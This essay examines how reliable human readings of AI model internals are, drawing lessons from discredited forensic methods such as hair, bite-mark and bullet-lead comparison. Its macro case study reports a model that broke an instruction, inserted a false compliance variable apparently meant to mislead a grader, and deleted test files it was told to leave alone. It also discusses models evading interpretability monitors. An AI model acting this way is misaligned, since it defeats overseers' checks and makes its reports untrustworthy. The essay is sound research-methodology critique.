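# Validation standards for human readings of AI model internals, and the lessons of discredited forensic methods

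## What a human reading of model internals is

A large language model learns to produce text from examples, and nobody writes out the steps it uses. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover some of those steps by looking inside the trained model. Researchers usually state their findings in sentences such as "the model picks its rhyme before it writes the line" or "the model suspects that someone is testing it." Both sentences are readings, or statements in words about what a model represents or computes, made by a person who has inspected the model's internals or a tool's description of them.

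Readings now appear in system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. Several are in Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, and others are in its April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Somebody may base a safety decision on a reading in a system card, so it matters how often such readings are wrong. Forensic laboratories were in a similar position for decades. Trained examiners compared hairs, bite marks and fingerprints by eye and testified to what they saw, long before anyone measured how often they were wrong.

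### Activations, features and labels

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Whatever information the model has extracted from the text so far is encoded somewhere in these activations.

A researcher learns little by inspecting the numbers one at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that single units tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can represent more concepts than it has units, provided each concept has its own direction in the space of activations and only a few concepts are active at once. Researchers call such a direction a feature when they take it to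 stand for a concept and give it a label.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find these directions. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a fixed direction and adds up the results, so that *h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a candidate feature and each *f* is how strongly it is present. Training rewards a close match with few strengths above zero. The match is never exact, and the missing part can affect the model's predictions. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

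An SAE produces numbered directions without names. To name one, a person or another language model collects the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. If the passages all concern leaked passwords and exposed databases, the label will be something like "security risks", though nothing in the SAE's training tied the direction to that phrase. Sharkey and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong. People project their own concepts onto a system that may use different ones, and even arbitrarily chosen directions can get plausible labels. In one experiment, annotators gave the same direction in a model called BERT very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. The review recommends treating every label as a hypothesis and adds that researchers in the field have commonly confused hypotheses with conclusions.

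So a feature label is already a reading. Unlike other readings, it is made once and then reused in every transcript where the feature activates, so any mistake in the label is repeated in each one.

A feature's label also doesn't show what the model does with the feature. Attribution graphs are meant to show this for one particular output. The method uses gradients (how much a small change in one number would change another) to estimate how strongly each feature influenced later features and the next word. The result is a diagram of labelled nodes and arrows, which a person then has to interpret. These graphs can overturn a first impression. For example, one led Anthropic to drop an early suspicion that Opus 4.6 was deceiving users about a tool's output.

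### Tools that answer in English

Two newer tools skip the labelling and produce prose. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question as input, and answers in words. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the researcher runs the target model on some text and collects its activations. The oracle's prompt names the layer they came from, contains one placeholder token per activation, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's processing, the software rescales each activation to the size of the numbers already at its placeholder, then adds it to them. The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes/no questions about texts, and passages whose neighbouring words it had to predict.

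An oracle's score can depend on how the question is worded. For each of their tests on models with secrets, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand, chose the better one using separate data, and reported its result. When Anthropic researchers trained their own oracles, simple rewordings raised or lowered the scores by up to ten percent. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Its answer would then reflect what any competent reader could infer from the text, and would provide little evidence of what the target model had inferred.

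Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation without being asked a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models as a pair. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is trained to reproduce the original activation from that description alone. Anthropic called its verbalizer an "activation oracle" in the Opus 4.6 card, although nobody asked it questions, and an "activation verbalizer" in the Mythos Preview card.

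Training begins with imitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet stops. The verbalizer learned to write such lists from activations and the reconstructor learned to go the other way. In the main phase, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer earns more reward the closer the reconstructed activation comes to the real one, while the reconstructor trains to shrink the same gap. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

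FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The imitation phase alone gives 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so reconstructing from the text loses between a fifth and two fifths of the variation.

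A high FVE does not prove that the descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in the objective requires a description to be readable, let alone correct, and in some early runs without the imitation phase, the text became garbled while FVE rose. But in their finished NLAs, paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowers FVE only slightly, which suggests that ordinary meaning carries most of the information, rather than a private code between the two models.

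A description with an ordinary meaning can still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text singles out an activation, which a wrong description can also do. If a verbalizer always wrote "a king" where the model had only registered "a dynasty", the reconstructor would learn the substitution and the score would not fall. An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is consistent with this argument. Descriptions always beat those of other activations, but did little better than chance against fluent alternatives containing false claims. Users nonetheless use the score as their main criterion, according to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026). More training does not solve the problem either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural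 Language Autoencoders*, found that all their evaluations improved early in training, but that extended training could worsen results on some of the auditing evaluations.

### From activations to a claim

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model in training takes into account how its work will be graded. Turning the model's activations into a sentence in a system card requires many choices, and people make most of them.

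Someone first has to decide how to choose the transcripts to examine. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed worrying concepts, found SAE features for them, and flagged training transcripts on which a feature's peak activation fell in the top one percent of a reference set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The pipeline discarded clusters where the feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as the model merely reading about deception, and people reviewed the most concerning of the rest. Choosing the concepts and deciding what counts as uninteresting or concerning all require judgement. On transcripts that resemble the reference set, the cut-off will also flag about one in a hundred for each feature even if nothing is wrong, so there will always be some to review.

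What a researcher reports about a model can also depend on which layer they read. Anthropic usually reads about two thirds of the way through the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in its reward system. An NLA from just before the midpoint produced text about those biases, while NLAs from the two-thirds layer named individual odd habits but never the motive behind them.

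The choice of token positions matters because running an NLA on every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. Auditors can sample positions at random or pick ones that look relevant. To measure unverbalized evaluation awareness (a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions suggested it, a rule they call arbitrary. In one scenario, this method detected less awareness than the model had openly written down, apparently because the sample mostly missed the relevant passage. Picking positions by hand avoids this problem but risks the opposite error, because descriptions taken from a suspicious line will describe something suspicious.

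Running the tool involves a human choice, though it looks mechanical. The verbalizer samples its words, so the same activation yields a different description each time, and someone decides how many descriptions to generate.

A person then reads the verbalizer's descriptions. The description of a single token can contradict itself and contain invented details. One description of a couplet about a man and a carrot included a quotation about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. This seems sensible, but it leaves the reader a good deal of discretion, because what counts as a theme rather than a stray remark depends partly on what the reader was looking for. Anyone can check a claim about the input against the text, but no comparable record exists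 for checking a claim about what the model was thinking.

The developer then selects which passages to quote. Fifty descriptions of around 500 tokens each come to about 25,000 tokens for one transcript, and a published case study quotes a few dozen words. Those quotations may be representative, but a reader of the system card cannot tell unless the developer also publishes the rest.

The last choice is how to word the sentence, especially which verb to use. A language model can do some of the earlier steps, as the one that grades NLA descriptions for awareness does, but people then make the judgement when they write its instructions.

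### The macro finding

One case from the Mythos Preview audit includes every step. In a training episode, the model was instructed to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts, but it wrote a script that used macros. At the top, it defined a variable, *No_macro_used=True*, that the rest of the code never used. Anthropic ran its verbalizer on the tokens of that line and got phrases including "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", "possibly to cheat detection" and "compliance marker... to signal to potential checkers". Other descriptions mentioned a grader and included guesses about what it would check. The model's visible text contained no reasoning about grading.

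Anthropic concluded that the model was reasoning about a presumed grader and saw the variable as a way to mislead it.

The observations are the instruction, the script with its macros, the false and idle variable, the absence of any talk of graders in the output, and the words the verbalizer produced. All of these are on the page. The rest is inference, and it comes in steps of increasing reach:

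1. The activations on that line carry information about checks or graders.
2. The model represents the variable as a means of misleading a grader.
3. That representation is why the model wrote the variable.

Step 1 has decent support. Graders and checkers come up on several tokens, and Anthropic regards consistent mention of a concept across positions as solid evidence that the activations represent it. Step 2 depends on particular words such as "trick" and "cheat", for which confabulation is a greater concern than for broad themes. Anthropic did not test step 3 and says so in the card. It could have done so, since elsewhere in the card its researchers suppress internal representations of being tested and measure how the model's behavior changes.

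In step 2, the verbalizer may have inferred the motive instead of reading it from the activation. A person who sees only the instruction and the script will suspect an attempt to fool an automated check, and Anthropic's own description of the script uses almost those words. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, and its training started from guesses about what a model must be thinking given a piece of text. If the activation encoded only the ban on macros and the variable's name, the verbalizer might have supplied the motive itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a verbalizer could in principle infer more than the activation encodes, but point out that it has less to work with because it receives one activation and never the whole transcript. That is a fair reply, though the motive is not hard to guess from a line that falsely claims compliance. The reading agrees with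 the behavior, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the two had come from independent sources.

The macro finding may well be correct in all three steps, but Anthropic states it more strongly in its summary for general readers than in the paper. In the paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the descriptions "suggest" reasoning about a grader. The summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that NLAs "revealed" that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. Both came out on the same day, so new evidence doesn't explain the stronger wording.

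A companion case in the system card required a different kind of human judgement, about which of two tools to believe. Mythos Preview deleted a test file after being told to leave the test files alone. The verbalizer's output mentioned grading on roughly a tenth of the tokens, but the SAE showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and to attribute the discrepancy to the SAE, which may have been too small to learn the feature.

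### Ways of being wrong, and how common the thing is

When a reader looks for a property, such as a hidden thought about the grader, reporting it where it is absent is a false positive, and missing it where it is present is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of cases *without* the property in which the reader reports it, and the false negative rate is the share of cases *with* the property in which the reader misses it. Most people want to know how likely a given report is to be right, which depends on both rates and on the base rate, meaning how common the property is among the cases examined.

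The invented counts below describe one reader, with a false positive rate of 4 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent, who goes through 10,000 transcripts in two scenarios.

| | Property in 1,000 transcripts | Property in 100 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Present and reported | 800 | 80 |
| Present and missed (false negatives) | 200 | 20 |
| Absent but reported (false positives) | 360 | 396 |
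| Absent and not reported | 8,640 | 9,504 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 69% | 17% |

The reader is equally good at detecting the property in both columns. When the property is rare, five in six reports are still mistakes, because far more transcripts without it could be wrongly flagged. Anthropic describes unspoken reasoning about graders during training as rare, so a search through ordinary training transcripts would look more like the right-hand column.

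In the macro transcript, the model broke a rule and then falsely stated that it had complied. Thoughts of misleading a grader are presumably much more common in such transcripts than in ordinary ones, so a reading that reports one is more believable here. But much of the evidence for that thought then comes from the transcript itself, and the reading deserves credit only for what it adds.

### Three uses of a reading

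How much error is tolerable depends on what the reading is for. Errors do the least harm when a reading is used only to suggest a hypothesis. A researcher investigating odd behavior runs an NLA, notices a theme, and then searches the training data or designs an experiment. A false positive wastes an afternoon. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend roughly this workflow, using NLAs to generate ideas and other, often more expensive, methods to test them. A tool that is wrong most of the time could still be useful for generating ideas.

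A reading must meet a higher standard when it is used to support a conclusion. When a system card cites a reading as evidence that a model conceals its reasoning, other people will repeat the conclusion without checking the activations, and most of them could not check because they lack access to the model. It therefore matters how often such readings produce false positives and whether other evidence supports the claim.

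The third use is in release decisions, when a developer ships a model, restricts it or holds it back partly because of what someone saw in its internals. Readings appear in both of the 2026 system cards, but Anthropic attributes its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release to the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In a release decision, the dangerous error is a false negative. A developer who wants to ship will look for reassurance in a reading that found no hidden aim and no unspoken suspicion of a test, but such a reading is reassuring only to the extent that the reader was likely to notice these things if they were there.

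## How forensic comparison methods came to be judged unreliable

Police often ask a forensic laboratory whether something from a crime scene, such as a hair or a bullet, came from a suspect. The examiner compares it with a sample from that suspect and looks for shared features. For much of the twentieth century, examiners in several forensic fields that used this method told American juries that they could identify the source.

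Once laboratories could reliably identify people from their DNA, they could check those claims by testing evidence from old cases to find out who had left it. By 2016, these tests had cleared 342 convicted defendants, 20 of whom had been sentenced to death. Roughly half of those convictions relied partly on expert testimony that used untested methods or made unsupported claims of accuracy, according to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers.

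### Microscopic hair comparison

A hair examiner compares a hair from the crime scene with the suspect's hairs under a microscope and judges whether their visible features match. At the trial of Santae Tribble, an FBI analyst testified that a hair from a stocking mask "matched in all microscopic characteristics". Tribble spent more than 20 years in prison before DNA tests showed that none of the 13 hairs was his and that one came from a dog.

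Supporters of microscopic hair comparison relied on a 1974 study by B. D. Gaudette and E. S. Keeping. One examiner classified 861 head hairs from 100 people by 23 characteristics, then compared the most similar ones under a microscope. Only nine of 370,230 pairs looked the same, which suggested a false positive rate below 1 in 40,000. But the examiner knew that every pair came from two different people, and could have avoided all nine errors by calling every pair different without looking.

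In 1990, two scientists at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police laboratory tried a similar design but included hairs from the same head. Their two examiners also made no false matches, but both examiners recognised only two of the 15 same-head pairs. They avoided false matches mostly by rarely declaring a match.

Results were worse when examiners did declare matches. In 1978, Gaudette gave three trainees one hair each and asked them to look for matches among hairs from 100 people. They named six hairs in total, and three were wrong. One trainee made all three errors. He had named four hairs, and withdrew one of the wrong ones after talking to colleagues. Gaudette and another experienced examiner then examined the two remaining wrong hairs. Each could rule out only one, and they ruled out different ones. When the Justice Department cited this study in 2016 in defence of hair comparison, it recorded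 one error for the trainee instead of three.

In 2002, FBI scientists used mitochondrial DNA to recheck 170 of the laboratory's old hair comparisons. Examiners had called the hairs indistinguishable in 80 of them, but the DNA showed that in nine of those 80 (11 percent) the hairs came from different people. The true share may be higher, because the test can rule out a source but cannot confirm one. Maternal relatives have the same mitochondrial DNA, and so do some strangers.

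The 11 percent figure is the share of reported matches that were wrong, which depends on how often the police had the right suspect as well as on the examiners' skill. The Justice Department correctly pointed out that this is not a false positive rate. PCAST accepted the point but considered the share of wrong matches in real cases "far more important", as it is for a juror who has just heard about a match.

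None of these studies looked at what examiners told juries. In 2012, the Justice Department and the FBI began to review testimony and laboratory reports from about 3,000 cases, in consultation with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. By April 2015, they had reviewed 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony counted against the defendant. The Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* reports that they found erroneous statements in 257 of these trials, or 96 percent. The defendant was sentenced to death in 35 of the trials, and 33 of those contained errors. Nine of the defendants had already been executed.

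NACDL's joint announcement, *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), attributes erroneous testimony or reports to 26 of 28 FBI analysts, so the errors were not confined to a few bad examiners. The Equal Justice Initiative's *FBI Admits Flawed Forensic Testimony Affected at Least 32 Death Penalty Cases* (2015) reports that these analysts had also trained 500 to 1,000 people in state and local laboratories.

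The reviewers counted a statement as erroneous if it claimed more than the science supported. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017) describes three kinds of error. Some examiners implied that a hair could have come from only one person. Others attached a probability to a match, although nobody knew how common any combination of features was. Others cited the number of cases they had worked on and matches they had made as evidence that their matches were correct, even though those earlier matches had not been checked.

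The 96 percent is the share of trials with overstated testimony, not the share of false matches. In many of those trials the hair may well have been the defendant's, but the jury had no way of knowing how much weight to give the match.

### Bite marks

Bite-mark examiners compare a wound with impressions of a suspect's teeth. The method works only if front teeth differ enough to tell people apart, skin records those differences, and an examiner can read them from the skin. In the 1990s, juries convicted Levon Brooks and Kennedy Brewer of separate child murders almost entirely on bite-mark testimony. Each man spent more than 13 years in prison before DNA tests identified the real killer, who confessed to both crimes.

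Researchers had found warning signs long before those trials. In a 1975 experiment that PCAST reviews, two examiners tried to match photographs of bites in pig skin to the teeth of the 24 volunteers who had made them. They got 28 percent wrong when the photographs showed fresh bites, 65 percent after an hour and 84 percent after a day. Two later studies of board-certified examiners gave false positive rates of about one in six. In one of these, the right set of teeth was nearly always among the options, which tends to make examiners look more accurate than they are.

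Bite mark examiners could not even agree on which injuries were bites. In an Australian study, 15 forensic dentists examined photographs of six injuries, five of which living victims had confirmed as bites. Their opinions varied widely on all six, and dentists with more than two decades of experience tended to disagree the most. One was certain that teeth had caused a particular injury because it resembled a recent case, while another doubted it, having "never seen anything like that". Both relied on experience, but nobody had ever told them which of their past judgements were right.

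Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Bitemark Analysis*, reviewed more than 400 sources for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. They found that the data supported none of the three assumptions. Bites by the same person on the same victim can look different, because skin stretches and people move. They also rejected the common fallback claim that the method can at least rule people out. NIST released the final version the following year with only minor changes.

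Sauerwein and colleagues note that a British dentist had already recommended in 1960 that courts never admit identifications from bite marks in flesh. PCAST thought the method was so unlikely to be made valid that it advised against spending much money on trying.

### Bullet lead

Hair and bite-mark examiners judged patterns by eye. Bullet-lead analysts used a precise instrument but still drew conclusions their evidence could not support.

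The FBI used bullet-lead analysis from the 1960s until 2005, mostly when investigators had no gun or the bullet was too damaged to show marks from the barrel. The examiner took three samples from each bullet and measured seven elements, including antimony, arsenic and copper. For each element, the examiner then worked out an average and a standard deviation (how much the measurements varied) for both bullets. Under the rule that the laboratory followed in practice, two bullets were "analytically indistinguishable" if the ranges of two standard deviations around their averages overlapped for all seven elements:

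|average₁ − average₂| ≤ 2 × (standard deviation₁ + standard deviation₂)

Examiners then testified that such bullets probably came from the same source, and in some cases jurors heard that this meant the same box of ammunition. The FBI claimed that its procedure would produce a false match only once in 2,500 comparisons.

In 2002, the FBI asked the National Research Council, which conducts studies for the US National Academies, to examine the method. Its report, *Forensic Analysis* (2004), approved of the chemistry, judging the instrument the best available and the choice of elements appropriate, but called for better quality control and a sounder statistical test.

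Matching composition did not show that two bullets came from the same box. Manufacturers cut bullets from large batches of molten lead, and the committee found that a single batch of uniform composition could yield anywhere from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets, enough to fill between 240 and 700,000 boxes of 50 cartridges. Bullets from boxes sold far apart might therefore match. Manufacturers also mixed bullets from different batches in storage bins before packing them, so two bullets from the same box might not match. The FBI's own researchers had found up to 14 distinct compositions in one box.

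Even if correct, the 1-in-2,500 figure measured only how often bullets of different composition would pass as the same. A juror needed to know how many other people nearby owned bullets that would also match, and nobody had the sales data to work that out. The National Research Council concluded that an examiner could say a match made it more probable that two bullets came from the same batch of lead, but that any mention of boxes of ammunition would be seriously misleading.

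On the day the study came out, the FBI stressed that the committee had found its instruments appropriate. That was true but did not answer the main criticism. The bureau dropped the method in 2005 but insisted that it still "firmly supports the scientific foundation of bullet lead analysis".

### The 2009 and 2016 reports

Congress then asked the National Research Council to review forensic science as a whole. *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), often called the National Academy of Sciences report, concluded that the problems were systemic and not just the fault of a few rogue analysts or weak laboratories. It was especially critical of the comparison methods, many of which had no good system for determining error rates and no studies of how rare the compared features were.

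In 2015, President Obama asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what more scientists could do to improve forensic science. The council proposed a two-part test. Each part matches a condition that federal courts already imposed on expert testimony.

A method has **foundational validity** if studies show that it is repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result each time), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. If the method follows fixed, quantitative steps, researchers can test each step separately. If it depends on human judgement, the council accepts only black-box studies, in which many examiners judge many samples with known answers and researchers count the errors. The examiners must have no information about the right answers, and the researchers must fix the analysis in advance.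 People with no stake in the outcome should run or oversee the study, and separate groups should reach similar results.

**Validity as applied** concerns how the method is used in a particular case. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can use the method reliably, and the records must show that they did so in this case. They should report the method's error rates and explain why the test samples resemble the evidence. They must also claim no more than the data support. If the method gives one false positive in 50, for example, they may not imply that it does better.

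The council applied the first part of the test to six methods and carried out a more limited review of hair comparison.

| Method | Foundational validity in 2016 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person, or a simple mixture of two | Yes | Researchers had measured the reliability of each step |
| Fingerprints from crime scenes | Yes | Two sound black-box studies, though with more errors than jurors would expect |
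| DNA from complex mixtures | Only in part | Some software worked for three people if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent; subjective analysis failed |
| Firearm marks | Not yet | Only one properly designed study |
| Marks tying a print to one particular shoe | No | No suitable studies |
| Bite marks | No | High error rates and poor agreement between examiners |
| Microscopic hair comparison | No | The studies cited in its defence did not support it |

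The fingerprint result shows that a method can depend on human judgement and still pass validation. Fingerprint examiners had long called their method infallible without much evidence. After the 2009 report, scientists at the FBI laboratory tested it and published an error rate, which was higher than examiners had claimed but which a court could use.

### What prosecutors and examiners replied

The National District Attorneys Association (2016), the largest organisation of American prosecutors, wrote to President Obama to dispute the report's logic. The Justice Department objected that the council had overlooked "numerous published research studies" that met its own criteria. The council responded by inviting everyone concerned to submit such studies (PCAST, 2017). Twenty-six parties replied, citing more than 400 papers, most of which the council had already read. In December 2016, the Justice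 Department told the council that it had no further studies to offer.

Several examiners' organisations argued that a method could be valid without a test of this kind. They pointed to research on how much hair or fingerprints vary between people, and to examiners' experience, training and accreditation. These are useful, but none of them measures how often an examiner is wrong. A committee of fingerprint specialists compared forensic science to medicine, in which doctors often act on judgement where evidence is lacking. The council replied that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit. The comparison would be stronger for police investigations, where a hunch can start a search for better evidence, but the council had deliberately left those out.

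The committee responsible for hair analysis admitted that nobody knew the method's error rate but maintained that this did not make the discipline "any less scientific". Yet without a known error rate, a juror cannot tell whether a match is strong evidence or almost worthless.

The developer of one program for analysing DNA mixtures told the council that his software needed no empirical testing because its mathematics made it impossible to incriminate the wrong person. The council was not persuaded. The mathematics may be sound, but the program also makes assumptions about what DNA mixtures look like, and those can be wrong. In one murder case, his program and a competitor's had given conflicting results on whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA.

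The critics were right about some things. The fingerprint committee feared that black-box studies would use up money needed to make subjective methods objective. The council agreed that objective methods were now the better investment where a method's error rate was already known. It also accepted that practitioners of an unvalidated method could skip black-box studies if they stopped testifying and developed an objective replacement.

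The council also went too far in writing that a match without an estimate of accuracy "has no probative value", meaning that it is no use as evidence. Evidence can have value even if nobody has measured it. The National Research Council took this view of bullet lead when it allowed examiners to say that a match made it more likely that the bullets came from the same batch. The value of such evidence is unknown, which is still a good reason to keep it from a jury, since jurors tend to greatly overestimate it. In one experiment, mock jurors estimated that examiners would wrongly match a hair or a bite mark about once in a million comparisons.

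### Why courts kept admitting the evidence

Judges had rules for keeping out bad science. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court rejected an early lie detector because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. This standard works badly when the field consists of people who practise the method for a living, such as the bite-mark examiners who generally accepted bite-mark analysis.

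The Supreme Court replaced the standard for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). It made trial judges responsible for checking that scientific testimony is reliable, and listed five things for them to consider:

- whether anyone can test the technique, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
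- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

Hair and bite-mark comparison should have done badly on testing and error rates. But the Court called the inquiry flexible, so a judge could put more weight on publications, professional standards and acceptance within the field, all of which the examiners could supply. Rule 702, the federal rule on expert witnesses, also allows experience to qualify an expert, and experience was these examiners' strongest qualification.

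Precedent was another major reason courts accepted these methods. Many courts admitted a method because earlier courts had done so, although no one had tested it when those courts ruled. A judge who excluded hair evidence would have had to depart from a long line of decisions and might have put old convictions in doubt. According to the blog Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law (2016), David Faigman and his co-authors wrote in a legal treatise that courts had "largely ignored" the near-consensus among academic scientists that much of this evidence was unsound.

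The early history of DNA evidence shows what judges could achieve by being stricter. Lawyers and scientists first hailed DNA as infallible too, although laboratories had no consistent rule for declaring a match. In *People v. Castro* (1989), a New York court examined the evidence in a 15-week hearing. Experts on both sides came to agree that it was unreliable, and the judge excluded it. Scientists then worked out better procedures, and DNA became the standard for judging other methods. They had help from a large community of biologists who used DNA for other purposes and had no cases to defend, while hair and bite-mark examiners had no such outsiders to correct them.

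Courts have been slow to change course, but some have. In January 2016, a Massachusetts judge overturned George Perrot's conviction, partly because the FBI had acknowledged errors in its hair testimony. A month later, the Texas Forensic Science Commission recommended a moratorium on bite-mark identifications in criminal trials. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled that a firearms examiner should not have told the jury without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The court found that the evidence supported only a statement that the marks on the bullets were consistent with that gun.

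An amendment to Rule 702, in effect since December 2023, requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's conditions. The expert's opinion must also reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts. The drafting committee explained that many courts had wrongly treated these questions as matters for the jury. It also advised forensic experts to avoid claiming complete certainty when their method is subjective. The rule still does not require a measured error rate, and it does little for people already in prison. Alabama's courts refused Charles McCrory a new trial even though the dentist who had matched his teeth to a bite mark had withdrawn that testimony. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in July 2024.

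### How far the comparison with model internals holds

Interpreting a verbalizer's descriptions of a model's activations resembles examining bite marks. In both cases, a person looks at a noisy record, decides which parts to ignore, and judges whether the rest fits a description. There is no fixed rule for when scattered mentions of a grader count as a theme, just as there was none for how closely a wound had to resemble a set of teeth. This is a subjective method by PCAST's definition, so the people who use it need to be tested along with the tool.

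Interpretability researchers also get little feedback. Hair examiners could work for decades without learning which of their matches were wrong, and a conviction would have seemed to confirm a match. DNA testing eventually settled many of those cases. No equivalent test can show what a model was representing in an old transcript, so an interpretability researcher could become very experienced without becoming more accurate.

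Anthropic already overstated its findings in the macro case, where it claimed more in its summary for general readers than in its paper. Hair examiners did something similar when they went from saying that hairs looked alike to saying that a hair came from a particular person.

The closest parallel is bullet lead. A researcher can record a model's activations exactly and compute an NLA's reconstruction score precisely, but the step from those numbers to a sentence about what they mean is weak. In the macro case, saying that "the activations on this line carry information about graders" is like saying that two bullets have the same composition, while saying that "the model wrote this line to mislead a grader" is like saying that they came from the same box. Judging the second claim requires knowing how often the verbalizer produces the same phrases when a model has no such motive, just as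 judging a bullet match requires knowing how many other bullets came from the same batch of lead. More precise measurement of the activations would not supply that rate.

In other ways, researchers who study models can test their methods much more easily than forensic scientists can. They can copy a model, run it again on the same text, change one sentence, or suppress a representation and see whether the behavior changes, whereas nobody can rerun a crime. They can also train a model to have a known secret and ask people to find it, while bite-mark researchers had to make test marks by clamping dental casts onto dead pigs. Tests that forensic scientists put off for decades might take an interpretability team weeks, so developers have less excuse for skipping them.

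Validation results for readings of model internals will not stay valid for as long as those for hair comparison. Human hair is the same now as it was in 1974, so a good estimate of the error rate from then would still hold today. Anthropic published system cards for two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, two months apart, and a false positive rate for readings of one model may not apply to the next, especially if researchers have also retrained the tool. The FBI began its review of hair testimony decades after the first of these trials, and a review that slow would be useless for a model that has already been replaced. Developers would have to repeat at least part of the validation for every new model.

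Another difference is that a model, unlike a hair, might change because people examine it. If a developer trains a model until a tool stops detecting deception, the deception may be gone, or the model may now represent it in a way that the tool misses. A team could cause the same problem unintentionally by trying several training runs and keeping the one with the most reassuring readings. Error rates measured before such training would then understate how often the tool is wrong.

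Questions about a model's internals can also be less clear than whether a hair came from the defendant's head, which has a definite answer. There may be no definite answer to whether a model "suspects" that it is being tested if, for example, its activations carry only a faint trace of the idea. Two careful readers could then disagree without either having made a mistake, so anyone who wants to count errors first has to say what would make a reading true.

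Finally, a defendant can challenge forensic evidence before a judge who has the power to exclude it, though judges have often failed to use that power. There is no such hearing for the readings in a system card. The developer trains the model, produces the readings, decides how much weight they deserve and publishes the result.

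## Measuring how often readings are wrong

People who use a method every day may have little idea how often it fails. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey in which 183 forensic examiners estimated the false positive rates of several disciplines. For pattern comparison, some thought false positives were impossible and others put the rate at one in two. When asked, 79 percent could not give a source for their estimates. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that the bureau made one error in every 11 million cases, but researchers later measured a rate thousands of times higher.

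Researchers measured how often forensic examiners were wrong by running black-box studies, so called because the researchers mark the examiners' answers and ignore the reasoning behind them. The best-known one tested fingerprint examiners.

### The FBI fingerprint study

In 2004, an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon. The examiner was wrong, and an FBI review committee recommended testing how well examiners perform. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the results of that test.

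A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, which someone left by accident, with an exemplar, which the police took from a known person. The researchers assembled 744 such pairs. The two prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in 224. Two random fingerprints are usually easy to tell apart, so for the different-finger pairs the researchers searched an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that closely resembled the latent ones.

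The 169 examiners had a median of ten years' experience. Each examined about 100 pairs over several weeks, using software that first showed the latent print alone. If the examiner judged it usable, the software then showed the exemplar, and the examiner chose "same source", "different sources" or "inconclusive". Examiners could not change earlier answers.

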